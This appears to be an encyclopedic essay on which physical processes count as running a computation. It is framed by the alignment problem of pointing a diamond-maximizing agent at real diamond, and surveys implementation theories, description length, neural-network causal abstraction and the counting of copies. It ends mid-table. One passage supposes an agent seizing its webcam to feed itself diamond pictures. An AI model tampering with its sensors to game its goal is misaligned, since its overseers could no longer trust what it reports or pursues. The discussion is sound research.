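# Formal accounts of which computations are physically instantiated

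## Diamonds, simulations and the meaning of "instantiated"

A computation is instantiated when a physical process carries it out. A laptop running a weather-forecasting program instantiates that program, but a printout of the program presumably does not. The general rule behind such judgements is hard to state. Philosophers of mind have looked for one because, if thinking is a kind of computation, the rule would help decide which physical systems think. It would also be useful to researchers in AI alignment, who study how to give AI systems the goals that their builders intend. An agent with goals about the physical world may come to suspect that its world is a program running somewhere else, or that computers in its world contain smaller worlds. It then needs to know which of the things in all these worlds its goals are about.

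The proposals come from several fields. Theories of implementation specify how the states of a physical system must match the states of a program. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory from AI alignment, uses an operation called the bridge transform to determine which facts about programs the physical world fixes. The universal distribution gives every possible output a weight that shrinks as the programs producing it get longer. On some views, every computation or every mathematical structure exists, and the only remaining question is how much each one counts.

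### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, set the problem of specifying an agent that would create as much diamond as it could, given an impossibly large but finite computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition. His definition counts the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of its number of neutrons. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. This goal avoids the need to specify human values, which are complicated and which nobody can write down, and the huge computer removes any worry about how much computation planning needs. It is still hard to connect the goal to the physical world.

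AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. It considers every program that might be turning its actions into its sensory inputs, and favours short programs that have predicted well so far. Suppose its input comes from a webcam. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment and mathematics, points out that the programmers know a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's next bits, but don't know what its inner workings stand for. A program may contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary program describes. Telling the agent to seek pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

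The best predictor might be a program that simulates a large universe in which a civilization evolves and starts predicting the bits. Anyone using that program to learn how much diamond the outer world contains would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that its members had worked out the answer.

### An agent that believes only in classical atoms

The programmers could try to avoid all this by fixing the form of the agent's beliefs in advance. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Every world the agent can represent is a list of classical atoms. The number 6 marks a carbon atom, and each atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it, so counting diamond means counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Each world also contains one computer that runs the agent, and a fixed function translates the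 light falling on the webcam into the agent's input. The agent starts with a probability for each world, updates on what it sees, and picks the action with the largest expected diamond count.

In the real universe, this agent's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. It cannot conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei with six protons, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest classical world that fits the data contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. In that world, everything a human would call a diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory. The count ignores such patterns because they are not 6s on the list of atoms. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer world that it believes surrounds the simulation, and Arbital acknowledges that it is not obvious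 what the agent would do as a result.

Arbital notes that an agent that gives zero probability to all worlds made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that thinks such worlds are possible but assigns them all the same utility. AIXI-atomic's actions therefore can't reveal whether it falsely believes that diamonds made of quarks are impossible or just doesn't value them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontological crisis" for the general predicament in which an agent replaces its model of the world and its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

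A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the difficulty is an artifact of the toy problem. The commenter argues that nobody sensible would hand-code a description of diamond into a fixed world-model, and that an agent that had learned from perception what a word refers to could use perception again to apply the word under new physics. This may well be right about how to point an agent at diamond, but it does not help much with simulations. An agent with a good learned concept of diamond still has to decide whether a computer's model of a diamond counts as diamond, and all the samples it learned from came from one level, whichever level that was.

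### Programs, universal machines and description length

A Turing machine is an idealized device that manipulates symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can compute anything that any other Turing machine can by executing instructions (a program) that encode the other machine's behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computation in Physical Systems*, 2010). Ordinary computers are universal too, apart from their limited memory.

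A universal machine is enough to simulate a world. Given a program that states some laws of physics and a starting arrangement of matter, it computes the later arrangements one after another. If the simulated matter includes a computer, that computer can run its own simulation. A world's level is its place in this chain of simulations, and the base level is the level of a world that no other world simulates.

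The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. In symbols, for a string x,

K(x) = min { length(p) : program p prints x and halts }.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop can print it, and besides the loop's fixed code the program needs only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. Most strings can't be compressed like this. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. No program can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, for every string, but a program can approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

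Shortest in which language, though? Grünwald and Vitányi answer with a compiler. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program that prints x, so the LISP length exceeds the Java length by at most the size of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse, and therefore

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

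where C depends on the two languages and not on x. For very long strings this constant hardly matters. For a single short one it can swamp everything else: *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, remarks that for any sequence one cares to pick, some machine gives it the lowest complexity possible.

### Whether it runs, and how much it counts

An agent that cares about simulated diamonds has to determine whether a given physical system runs the simulation and how much the diamonds in it are worth. People often confuse these questions. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik distinguishes them in the case of suffering in digital minds, asking what sorts of things can suffer and by how much. Two people may agree that two computers run the same program but disagree about whether both together are worth twice as much as one.

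A match between a program and a physical system also does not settle whether the system runs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a storm does not necessarily compute anything just because a meteorologist's program models it.

A simulated diamond is a part of a running program's state that plays the role of diamond within the simulated physics, for example a cluster of data structures representing carbon atoms, each with four bonds. It contains no nuclei with six protons, so it does not meet the physical definition of diamond. But an agent inside a simulation would find that nothing around it meets that definition either, including the stones it had always called diamonds.

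Five cases separate the possible answers.

1. Base against simulated diamond. One diamond consists of carbon at the base level, and another exists only in a program that runs there. The case turns on whether the simulated diamond counts at all, and if so, whether it counts for less.

2. One run against two. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two identical deterministic computers that run the same program in exact lockstep, and asks whether the simulated mind then has one stream of experience or two. Put a diamond in the place of the mind, and the issue is whether the second run adds any diamond.

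3. Thin against thick hardware. Tomasik considers an electronic brain whose wires double in thickness while its program stays the same. Bostrom starts from a thick wire and slides a sheet of insulation down the middle, and after the same treatment of every part, one thick computer has become two thin ones.

4. A simulation inside a simulation. A computer at the base level simulates a world, and a computer in that world simulates another, which contains a diamond. The base hardware does all the physical work, yet the diamond lies two levels down.

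5. A rock relabelled as a computer. A rock warms up in the sun through four successive temperatures, and an observer labels them 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also what a circuit that keeps flipping one bit would produce. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Hilary Putnam's argument that similar groupings of a rock's states, such as one that reads ABABABA, can match it to any machine with finitely many states and no input. If the argument holds, some labelling turns the rock into a simulation full of diamonds.

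Suppose an agent that values diamonds has a fixed stock of matter and energy, and can use it either to make one diamond out of carbon or to run a simulation that contains 1,000. If the carbon diamond has weight 1 and each simulated diamond has weight w, the simulation is better when w is greater than 1/1,000. If a second run of the same simulation counts in full, the agent might do better by splitting its hardware into two thinner computers, for a total of 2,000w. If weight is proportional to the thickness of the hardware, splitting gains nothing. If a rock counts as running the simulation once its states are suitably relabelled, any rock already contains as many simulated diamonds as anyone could want, and the agent has no reason to build the computer. The agent also may not know whether its own carbon is simulated. If it is, w compares diamonds at two levels of simulation.

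### What would make a weighting principled

Any value of the weight w yields a decision, but a principled value needs a justification independent of the answer one wanted. Setting w to 0 because simulated diamonds seem fake, or to 1 because excluding them seems parochial, only expresses a reaction as a number.

The weighting should also stay the same when someone renames a system's states or rewrites the programs in another language. De Blanc sets the first of these conditions for translating goals between world-models: the translation should depend on the models' structure, not on the labels of their states. The condition about languages is harder to meet. Suppose an object's weight halves with each extra bit of description, and a change of language adds ten bits to the description of the simulated diamonds but none to that of the carbon one. This divides w by 1,024, which is enough to reverse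 a choice between 1,000 simulated diamonds and one carbon diamond.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove this dependence by weighting the universal computers. He let them emulate one another at random, expecting unnatural computers to be hard to emulate, and looked for the distribution the process would settle into. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all computers, although restricting the set can remove some of the dependence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a bad choice of universal machine can also have drastic consequences for how AIXI behaves. A weighting might still partly meet the condition if a change of language altered the weights without reversing any choice the agent actually faces.

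Totals should be finite, since an agent cannot compare two infinite amounts of diamond by size. Weighting each program by 2^(-length) helps. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that these weights sum to at most 1 over any set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another (Kraft's inequality). Each program of length l corresponds to an interval of width 2^(-l) between 0 and 1, and under that condition the intervals never overlap. But a bounded sum of weights does not guarantee a bounded amount of diamond. A number of the form 2^m takes only on the order of log m bits to describe, so short programs can describe worlds with 2^m diamonds, and as m increases the amount of diamond grows much faster than the weight falls.

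Finally, the weighting must be able to rank actions, which a finite total does not guarantee. Bostrom describes an infinite universe in which random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If only the existence of each kind of state mattered, and not the number of its instances, no action could change the total. The same problem would arise for diamonds and simulations, because every possible arrangement of carbon and every simulation that a finite computer could run would already exist somewhere in such a universe. The total would be the same whether the agent built one diamond or 1,000.

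## When a physical system implements a program

Philosophers say that a system that carries out a program "implements" it, so an account of implementation is a criterion for instantiation. One of the earliest accounts, now called the simple mapping account, goes back to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a physical system performs a computation when two conditions hold.

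1. Some mapping takes the system's physical states, or groups of them, to the states of the computation.
2. If the system is in a physical state that maps onto s₁, and the computation goes from s₁ to s₂, then the system next enters a physical state that maps onto s₂.

Groups are necessary because a physical system usually has far more states than a program. In a memory chip, for instance, one range of voltages stands for 0 and another for 1. But the two conditions put no limit on what may go into a group, and Putnam's later argument about rocks depends on this.

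### Putnam's argument

The argument comes from the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It applies to any ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, and to any finite-state automaton without input. Such an automaton is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each one. Chalmers quotes much of the proof, which goes as follows.

1. An ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total state at two different times, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it and changing it.
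2. Cut a period of time into intervals. Let s₁ contain every total state that the system passes through in the first interval, s₂ every one in the next, and so on. By step 1, these collections never overlap.
3. Choose any automaton without input, and write down the states it would go through, such as ABABABA.
4. Let the physical state a be "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and let b be "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Map a to A and b to B.
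5. The system goes through a and b in the order in which the automaton goes through A and B, and each state causes the next. So the system implements the automaton.

The rock warming in the sun has only four states to label, so the construction is short. The third column below gives the labels for bit-flipping, and the last column gives the labels for a small simulated world.

| Time | Rock's temperature | Label as a two-state machine | Label as a simulated world |
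|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | T | 0 | Loose carbon atoms |
| 8:01 | T+1 | 1 | The atoms draw together |
| 8:02 | T+2 | 0 | Bonds form |
| 8:03 | T+3 | 1 | A diamond |

The machine's physical state 0 is the rock having temperature T or T+2, and its physical state 1 is the rock having temperature T+1 or T+3. All three of the rock's transitions follow the machine's rule. A longer simulation only requires dividing time more finely.

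Many people first object that "T or T+2" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers does not rely on this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Peter Godfrey-Smith develops the objection by requiring the physical states in a group to resemble one another. The rock fails this requirement because T is more similar to T+1 than to T+2. The requirement needs a standard for how much resemblance is enough, and in which respects. That standard is hard to set for ordinary computers, because the same value may be stored in a chip at one moment and on a disk the next.

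### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers accepts the first four steps and disputes the fifth. He argues that an implementation must make the right transitions reliably, whatever the circumstances, not just on one occasion. If a cloud had covered the sun at 8:01, the rock might never have reached T+2. Putnam had argued that an omniscient being who knew the system's state could work out the rest of its history, but this being also needed to know every outside influence on the system during that history.

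The rule must also hold for states that don't occur in a given run. An automaton may have a rule leading from state C to state D, even though a particular run only alternates between A and B. Putnam's construction matches the run but gives the unused states no physical counterparts.

Both gaps are easy to fill. Suppose the system contains a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Write [i, j] for clock reading i and dial position j. With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1], ... map onto the automaton's actual run. If that run leaves out some state P, map [1, 2] onto P and [2, 2], [3, 2], ... onto the states that follow P. Further dial positions cover any states still missing. Every counterfactual is now true, because if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through the successors of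 P. Chalmers concludes that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. He suggests that radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial.

This is a problem for anyone counting diamonds. A program consisting of physical laws and a starting arrangement of matter takes no input, so a rock with a steady clock and enough possible scratches would run every such program, including those that describe worlds full of diamonds.

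An automaton with inputs is harder to implement trivially, since the system has to respond differently to each input. But Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Suppose one program always prints 0, and another tests whether its input is prime and then prints 0 regardless. A machine that runs the first program also implements the second if it has a dial and such a record.

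### Machines with independent parts

Chalmers's solution is to use a different kind of machine, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Each state of a CSA consists of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule determines each component's next value from the present values of all the components. A physical system implements the CSA if it divides into separate regions, one for each component, and every transition in the rule holds causally, including transitions from combinations of values that never occur.

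Consider a machine with two bits. At each step, the first bit takes the old value of the second, and the second becomes 1 if the two old bits differed and 0 otherwise. Starting from 01, the machine goes to 11, then 10, then back to 01. The warming rock matches this run if we label its four temperatures 01, 11, 10 and 01. But the temperature belongs to the whole rock, and the two bits aren't held in separate regions, so nobody could change one bit alone and see whether the other then responded correctly.

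The condition becomes very hard to meet as the machine grows, because the rule must hold from every possible state. A CSA with 300 one-bit components has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer meets the condition because its circuits apply the same operations whatever its memory contains.

Chalmers admits that the definition still lets in some false implementations. If every component keeps a complete record of all the components' previous values, a suitable labelling can again match any rule. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system could exist for long in a universe like this one, but Chalmers would like to exclude it in principle too. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

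The definition may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data around, so a simulated atom has no fixed region of its own. But the definition must require separate regions, because Chalmers shows that a CSA would otherwise be no harder to implement than an automaton without parts. He proposes treating such a computer as implementing a more complicated CSA, mathematically related to the intended one.

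Tim Maudlin raised a deeper worry about the counterfactuals in 1989, suggesting that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could not plausibly change the system's conscious experience. Suppose a computer is simulating 1,000 diamonds, and somebody cuts a wire that this run will never use. The computer no longer satisfies every transition in the program's rule, so it no longer implements that program, even though the run is unchanged. Chalmers could reply that the damaged computer implements a slightly different program containing the same diamonds, which seems right for one wire. But after enough cuts, the machine can produce only a single fixed history, and it is hard to say which cut removed the diamonds, so perhaps implementation comes in degrees.

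In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by giving up Putnam's full conclusion and defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through. Anyone who thinks that simulated diamonds depend only on what actually happens in a run needs some other reason to deny that rocks contain them.

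### Causes and functions

Causal accounts require each physical state to cause the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the rock: temperature T does not cause T+1, because the sun heats the rock. But a clock's states may well cause one another, so the causal requirement must be combined with Chalmers's requirement of independent parts to deal with the clock and dial. The causal requirement also implies that everything with causal structure computes something. Chalmers accepts this, and says that most systems implement some two-state machine but only a small fraction implement any given complex CSA.

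On mechanistic accounts, rocks compute nothing. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a computing mechanism by its function, which is to generate output strings from inputs, and a rock's parts have no such function. Mechanistic accounts can also explain mistakes. If a faulty calculator prints 5 for 2 + 2, it can count as failing to do its job, whereas on a causal account it correctly computes some other function.

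This account makes implementation depend on functions, so Putnam's problem comes back if functions depend on how people choose to see things. Suppose lightning in a scrapyard happened to assemble a working computer that ran the diamond simulation. Nobody designed it, and no process selected it for anything, so on some theories of function its parts would have no functions. The account would then imply that there are no simulated diamonds, for a reason unrelated to what the machine is doing.

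Anderson and Piccinini proposed a "robust mapping account" in 2024 that does not mention functions. Their main condition is that a physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto. The rock violates this condition because someone who knows its temperature can tell whether the computation is at the first 1 or the second, which someone who knows only the label 1 can't.

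### How much work the labelling may do

Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that Putnam's mappings are constructed after the fact, by someone who already has the whole history of the computation and matches the rock's states to it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) gives this objection a mathematical form, using a waterfall instead of a rock.

Suppose the waterfall has n different initial states, s₁ to sₙ, and each sᵢ leads to a different final state tᵢ. For any reordering σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label each initial state sᵢ with i and each final state tᵢ with σ(i). Under this labelling, the waterfall computes σ, which could encode good chess moves. The labelling is correct for all n initial states, so asking what would have happened from a different one does not rule it out.

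But to get chess advice from the waterfall, somebody would have to translate a position into an initial state and the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks any procedure for doing this would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar amounts of time and memory.

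Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. They count a problem in P as hardest if a program with restricted resources, for example a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n, can use its answers to solve every other problem in P. If the program were limited only to the number of steps allowed in P, it could ignore the answers and solve the other problem unaided, so every problem in P would qualify. Aaronson argues that calling a chess program and a waterfall equivalent has content only if the translation between them runs on a machine too weak to solve either problem.

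Applied to diamonds, the rule would require that reading the simulated diamonds off a system's states take much less computing power than simulating them. The rock with the clever labels fails because whoever writes the labels has to run the simulation first. The rule has weaknesses. Aaronson's claim about waterfalls is a conjecture, and nobody has proved that machines with logarithmic memory are weaker than machines that run in polynomial time. These categories also describe how time and memory requirements grow as problems get larger, but a single run of one simulated world has a fixed size. Aaronson acknowledges the same limitation for chess, because perfect play on an ordinary board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is technically a constant. In his experience, growth rates usually explain practical difficulty anyway.

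### A recording and a lookup table

Suppose a computer runs the diamond simulation once and saves its entire memory at every step. A player then displays the saved states in order. Suppose also that another device holds the present state of the simulated world in separate memory cells and has a giant list giving the next state for every possible state. At each step, it finds the present state in the list and copies the entry beside it. The definitions give these verdicts on whether each system implements the simulation.

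| Requirement | Relabelled rock | Recording | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactuals, states without parts | Only with a clock and a dial | Only with a clock and a dial | Yes |
| Independent parts (Chalmers) | No | No | Yes, unless the mechanism must be uniform |
| Causes | No | No | Yes |
| Functions (Piccinini) | No | No, its function is to copy | Yes, by a different mechanism |
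| Cheap labelling (Aaronson) | No, if the conjecture holds | Yes, for that one run | Yes |

The recording fails the test of independent parts because its frames do not depend on one another. If someone deletes an atom from frame 50, the atom still appears in frame 51. Chalmers similarly remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the right states without being a cognitive system. A limit on labelling does not exclude the recording, because the saved states are already in a readable code and finding the diamonds in them takes hardly any work. The limit excludes the recording only if the system must also handle starting arrangements that the original run never used.

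The lookup table passes nearly every test, since changing one cell does lead to the right next state. Its problem is size, because a simulated world with just 300 bits would need 2³⁰⁰ entries. Aaronson discusses a related table that stores a suitable reply to every possible history of a conversation. If conversations are limited to 10²⁰ bits, the table is finite but too large to fit inside the observed universe. Some philosophers have concluded that compactness is what matters, because a program small enough to exist can hold such conversations only if it represents concepts and can reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to make program size a criterion of sentience. An agent looking for diamonds can probably leave the question open, because it will never encounter such a table.

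### Neural networks under arbitrary mappings

Researchers who try to find the algorithms inside neural networks have to choose labellings. One method, causal abstraction, treats an algorithm as variables that influence one another and maps parts of the network onto those variables. To test a mapping, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity that another input produces, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. These experiments test counterfactuals of the kind Chalmers requires.

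Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test excludes almost nothing if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each.
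- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. The proof builds the mapping layer by layer. The network's activity still contains the whole input, and the spare neurons can preserve information about earlier variables. The mapping can therefore use what the algorithm would do to select activity that makes the network give the matching answer. The algorithm's structure comes from the mapping, just as the chess came from the labels assigned to the waterfall. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

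Such mappings can be found by training, so the theorem may matter in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, meaning that both pairs contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. The match between the network and two plausible algorithms got much worse in the third layer with linear mappings, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the match was over 80%.

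They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the missing word was the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm had a single internal variable recording the order of the names. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, at every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training, yet an algorithm that solves it could still be matched to them. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

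Accuracy stayed near 50% for one vector-task algorithm with every kind of mapping, although further experiments suggested that the trained mapping was too small. More importantly, accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. A mapping that fails on new names has probably memorized cases, and requiring labellings to carry over to new cases would exclude it.

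Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would also have blocked the theorem's construction, because its mappings mix together all the neurons in a layer before dividing the result into variables. But the experiments suggest that this requirement has a drawback. Mappings that used the neurons without mixing them generally matched worst, even for networks that had learned the task, and there is much evidence that networks spread information across many neurons. Linear mappings are a compromise, and in the largest language model their accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings and see no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy.

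### The rock and the simulated diamond

The simple mapping account implies that the relabelled rock runs the diamond simulation, which is a good reason to reject the account. Requiring counterfactuals is not enough by itself. Requiring independent parts excludes the rock along with its clock and dial. Limiting the labelling also excludes it, but on the grounds that the simulation takes place in the labeller's head. With either the independent-parts requirement or the labelling limit, an agent that values simulated diamonds has to build a computer to get them. The exact boundary remains vague, especially for damaged computers and systems that spread their information widely.

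An ordinary computer that simulates a diamond implements the simulation whether or not anyone interprets it, but it does not follow that the computer contains diamond. Chalmers once parodied the claim that programs are too abstract to produce minds by offering a mock proof that a cake recipe, being mere syntax, could never produce anything crumbly. Following the recipe with flour and butter does produce crumbs, but simulating the baking on a computer does not. Minds might depend only on causal organization, as Chalmers finds plausible, while crumbliness also depends on ingredients. If being diamond also depends on ingredients, simulated diamonds have weight 0 however faithful the simulation. If any pattern with the right causal organization counts as diamond, they have some positive weight.

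No account of implementation can tell us how many implementations of a program there are, because each account gives only a criterion for whether a given system implements a given program. In Bostrom's example, a sheet of insulation divides a thick computer into two thin ones. The thick computer and each of the thin ones meet the criterion, but the definitions contain no rule for adding these implementations up.

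## Degrees of instantiation and the counting of copies

When two identical computers run the same program in lockstep, each implements it, but it is less clear that the second run adds anything. Bostrom considered this question for conscious brains. He used "duplication" for the thesis that two brains in identical states have two streams of experience, and "unification" for the thesis that they share one. Introspection could not decide between them, because everything would feel the same either way.

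### The case for Duplication

Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also cause no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this implausible. In the infinite universe he describes, which already contains every brain state, Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause pain.

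He also argues from the nature of evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, a few deceived observers read 3.1 K even if 2.7 K is correct. A reading of 2.7 K is still good evidence, because observers get the right reading far more often than the wrong one. Under Unification, however, each possible experience of reading either number would occur exactly once, and there are presumably as many such experiences for one number as for the other. The reading would then not be evidence of the temperature.

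Unification also makes experience depend on remote events. A brain might start having experiences at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else in space or time, and stop at 10:34, when it enters states that a distant brain has already been through.

The argument about pain is that Unification is false because its consequences would be unwelcome, but that is weak evidence about brains. The argument about temperature is harder to dismiss, because anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of how observations can support a theory in an infinite universe.

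Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own stream of experience.

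Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, defend counting identical runs separately with a thought experiment about betting. A computer runs ten groups of 100 simulated people. The people within each group are identical, and each group has bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. After the race, the program makes an unnoticeable change to each of the 100 winners, so that no two are identical. If identical runs count as one, there were ten people before the race, and now there are 100 winners and nine losers. Each person's chance of having won has jumped from 1/10 to 100/109, perhaps before anyone has seen the result. The consequence is even worse if the winners count separately from the start because they will differ later. Everyone should then feel 92% sure of winning as soon as the bets are placed, which would mean that information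 had travelled backwards in time.

### Splitting a wire

If copying a computer creates a second stream, that stream must appear at some point during the copying. When Bostrom splits his thick wire, the only candidate he finds is the moment when insulation is inserted between the halves. Drawing an imaginary plane along the wire beforehand changes nothing, and moving the insulated halves apart afterwards changes nothing relevant.

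Insulating the upper half of a wire from the lower half doesn't change the signals in the wire if no current was crossing between them. Without the insulation, however, current could have flowed around an obstacle in the upper half by passing through the lower half. If the whole machine is divided this way, its halves could respond to different inputs by carrying out different computations. The number of streams of computation therefore depends on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

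Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, needed a general counting rule because he hoped to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics from numbers of implementations. Counting all the valid mappings gives absurd totals. Suppose a machine's switches all sit at +s or −s, where s is a whole number from 1 to n, and only the sign matters to the computation. A mapping may recognize some values of s and be undefined for the rest. For any given s, 2^(n−1) such mappings recognize it, so with n = 11 one machine would count as running its program 1,024 times. One rule Mallah considers counts implementations separately only if each could start in any of its states regardless of the states of the others. A program's total is the largest number of implementations that are independent in this way. Under this rule, the thick computer counts as one implementation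 and the two insulated computers count as two.

Engineers can also add the insulation gradually. If they split one component and rejoin the wires on either side of it, they get a duplicated logic gate, which Bostrom thinks is far too simple to have experiences. As they split longer stretches, some of these become complex enough to support a fragment of experience on their own. The stream of experience then exists once, except for those fragments, which exist twice.

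Alternatively, the engineers insert a leaky sheet everywhere at once. At any moment, each point on the sheet lets a signal through with probability P. When P is high, the halves normally interact constantly. But in an extremely rare run, every point happens to block its signals from start to finish, and the halves behave like two separate computers. It is hard to say whether such a run contains one stream or two.

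### Lucky runs and fractional amounts

The same difficulty arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each part has a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes overrides it. If no device interferes during a run, Bostrom judges that the program has run. If some devices interfere but happen to produce the right outputs, he judges that a chance process has only mimicked the program.

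The difficult case is a computer in which every part is unreliable. If each logic gate has a 99% chance of giving the correct output, a run of 1,000 operations will be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. Bostrom considers one of these error-free runs and imagines making the gates less and less reliable, until their outputs are random. The program certainly runs at the start of this series and certainly doesn't at the end. He finds it implausible that all the experience vanishes at some exact percentage. Nor can part of the experience vanish first, since every part of the circuit is equally unreliable.

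Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly. A lucky run might contain 0.85 of a stream of experience, and a partly divided computer 1.78 streams. A pain of quantity 0.3 feels exactly like a pain of quantity 1, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. *Experience size*, a later essay on welfare, similarly argues that experiences differ in "size" as well as in how good or bad they feel. Bostrom adds that if one instead calls it indeterminate whether the program ran, fractions would still usefully refine a concept too blunt for such cases.

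He gives no formula for the fraction, and the argument from smoothness is compatible with very different ones. One could rescale each gate's reliability so that random outputs score 0, which gives 0.98 for a 99% gate, or use the probability that the whole run goes right, which gives about 0.00004. Both change smoothly, and they nearly agree when the gates are either fully random or perfectly reliable. For a lucky run that simulates 1,000 diamonds, however, the first formula gives 980 diamonds and the second gives about 0.04.

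### Oesterheld's formula

Degrees can also come from how well a description fits a physical system. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to formalize the moral theory that one should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. A physical description of the world doesn't specify who has preferences. He models worlds as cellular automata, in which cells each hold one of finitely many values and change together by a fixed rule. A structure is a finite set of cells with their values at one time. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

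Oesterheld draws no line between agents and other structures. He defines the degree to which a structure str at time i has the goal u, using Bayes' theorem:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

He treats u as the hypothesis that someone who wanted to maximize u chose the structure, because a structure consists only of cells and there is no hidden fact about its true intentions for this probability to describe. The likelihood, P(str@i | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure at that time. The prior, P(u), is the plausibility of the goal, and he suggests making it smaller for goals that take longer to describe. The denominator adds up likelihood times prior over all goals, so the degrees for one structure sum to 1.

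The idea reverses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats systems as if they were agents and stays neutral on whether true agency requires more.

Take four cells with two possible values each, so that there are 16 possible structures. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

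| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0.90 | 0.0625 | 0.05625 | 0.51 |
| More diamond | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04500 | 0.40 |
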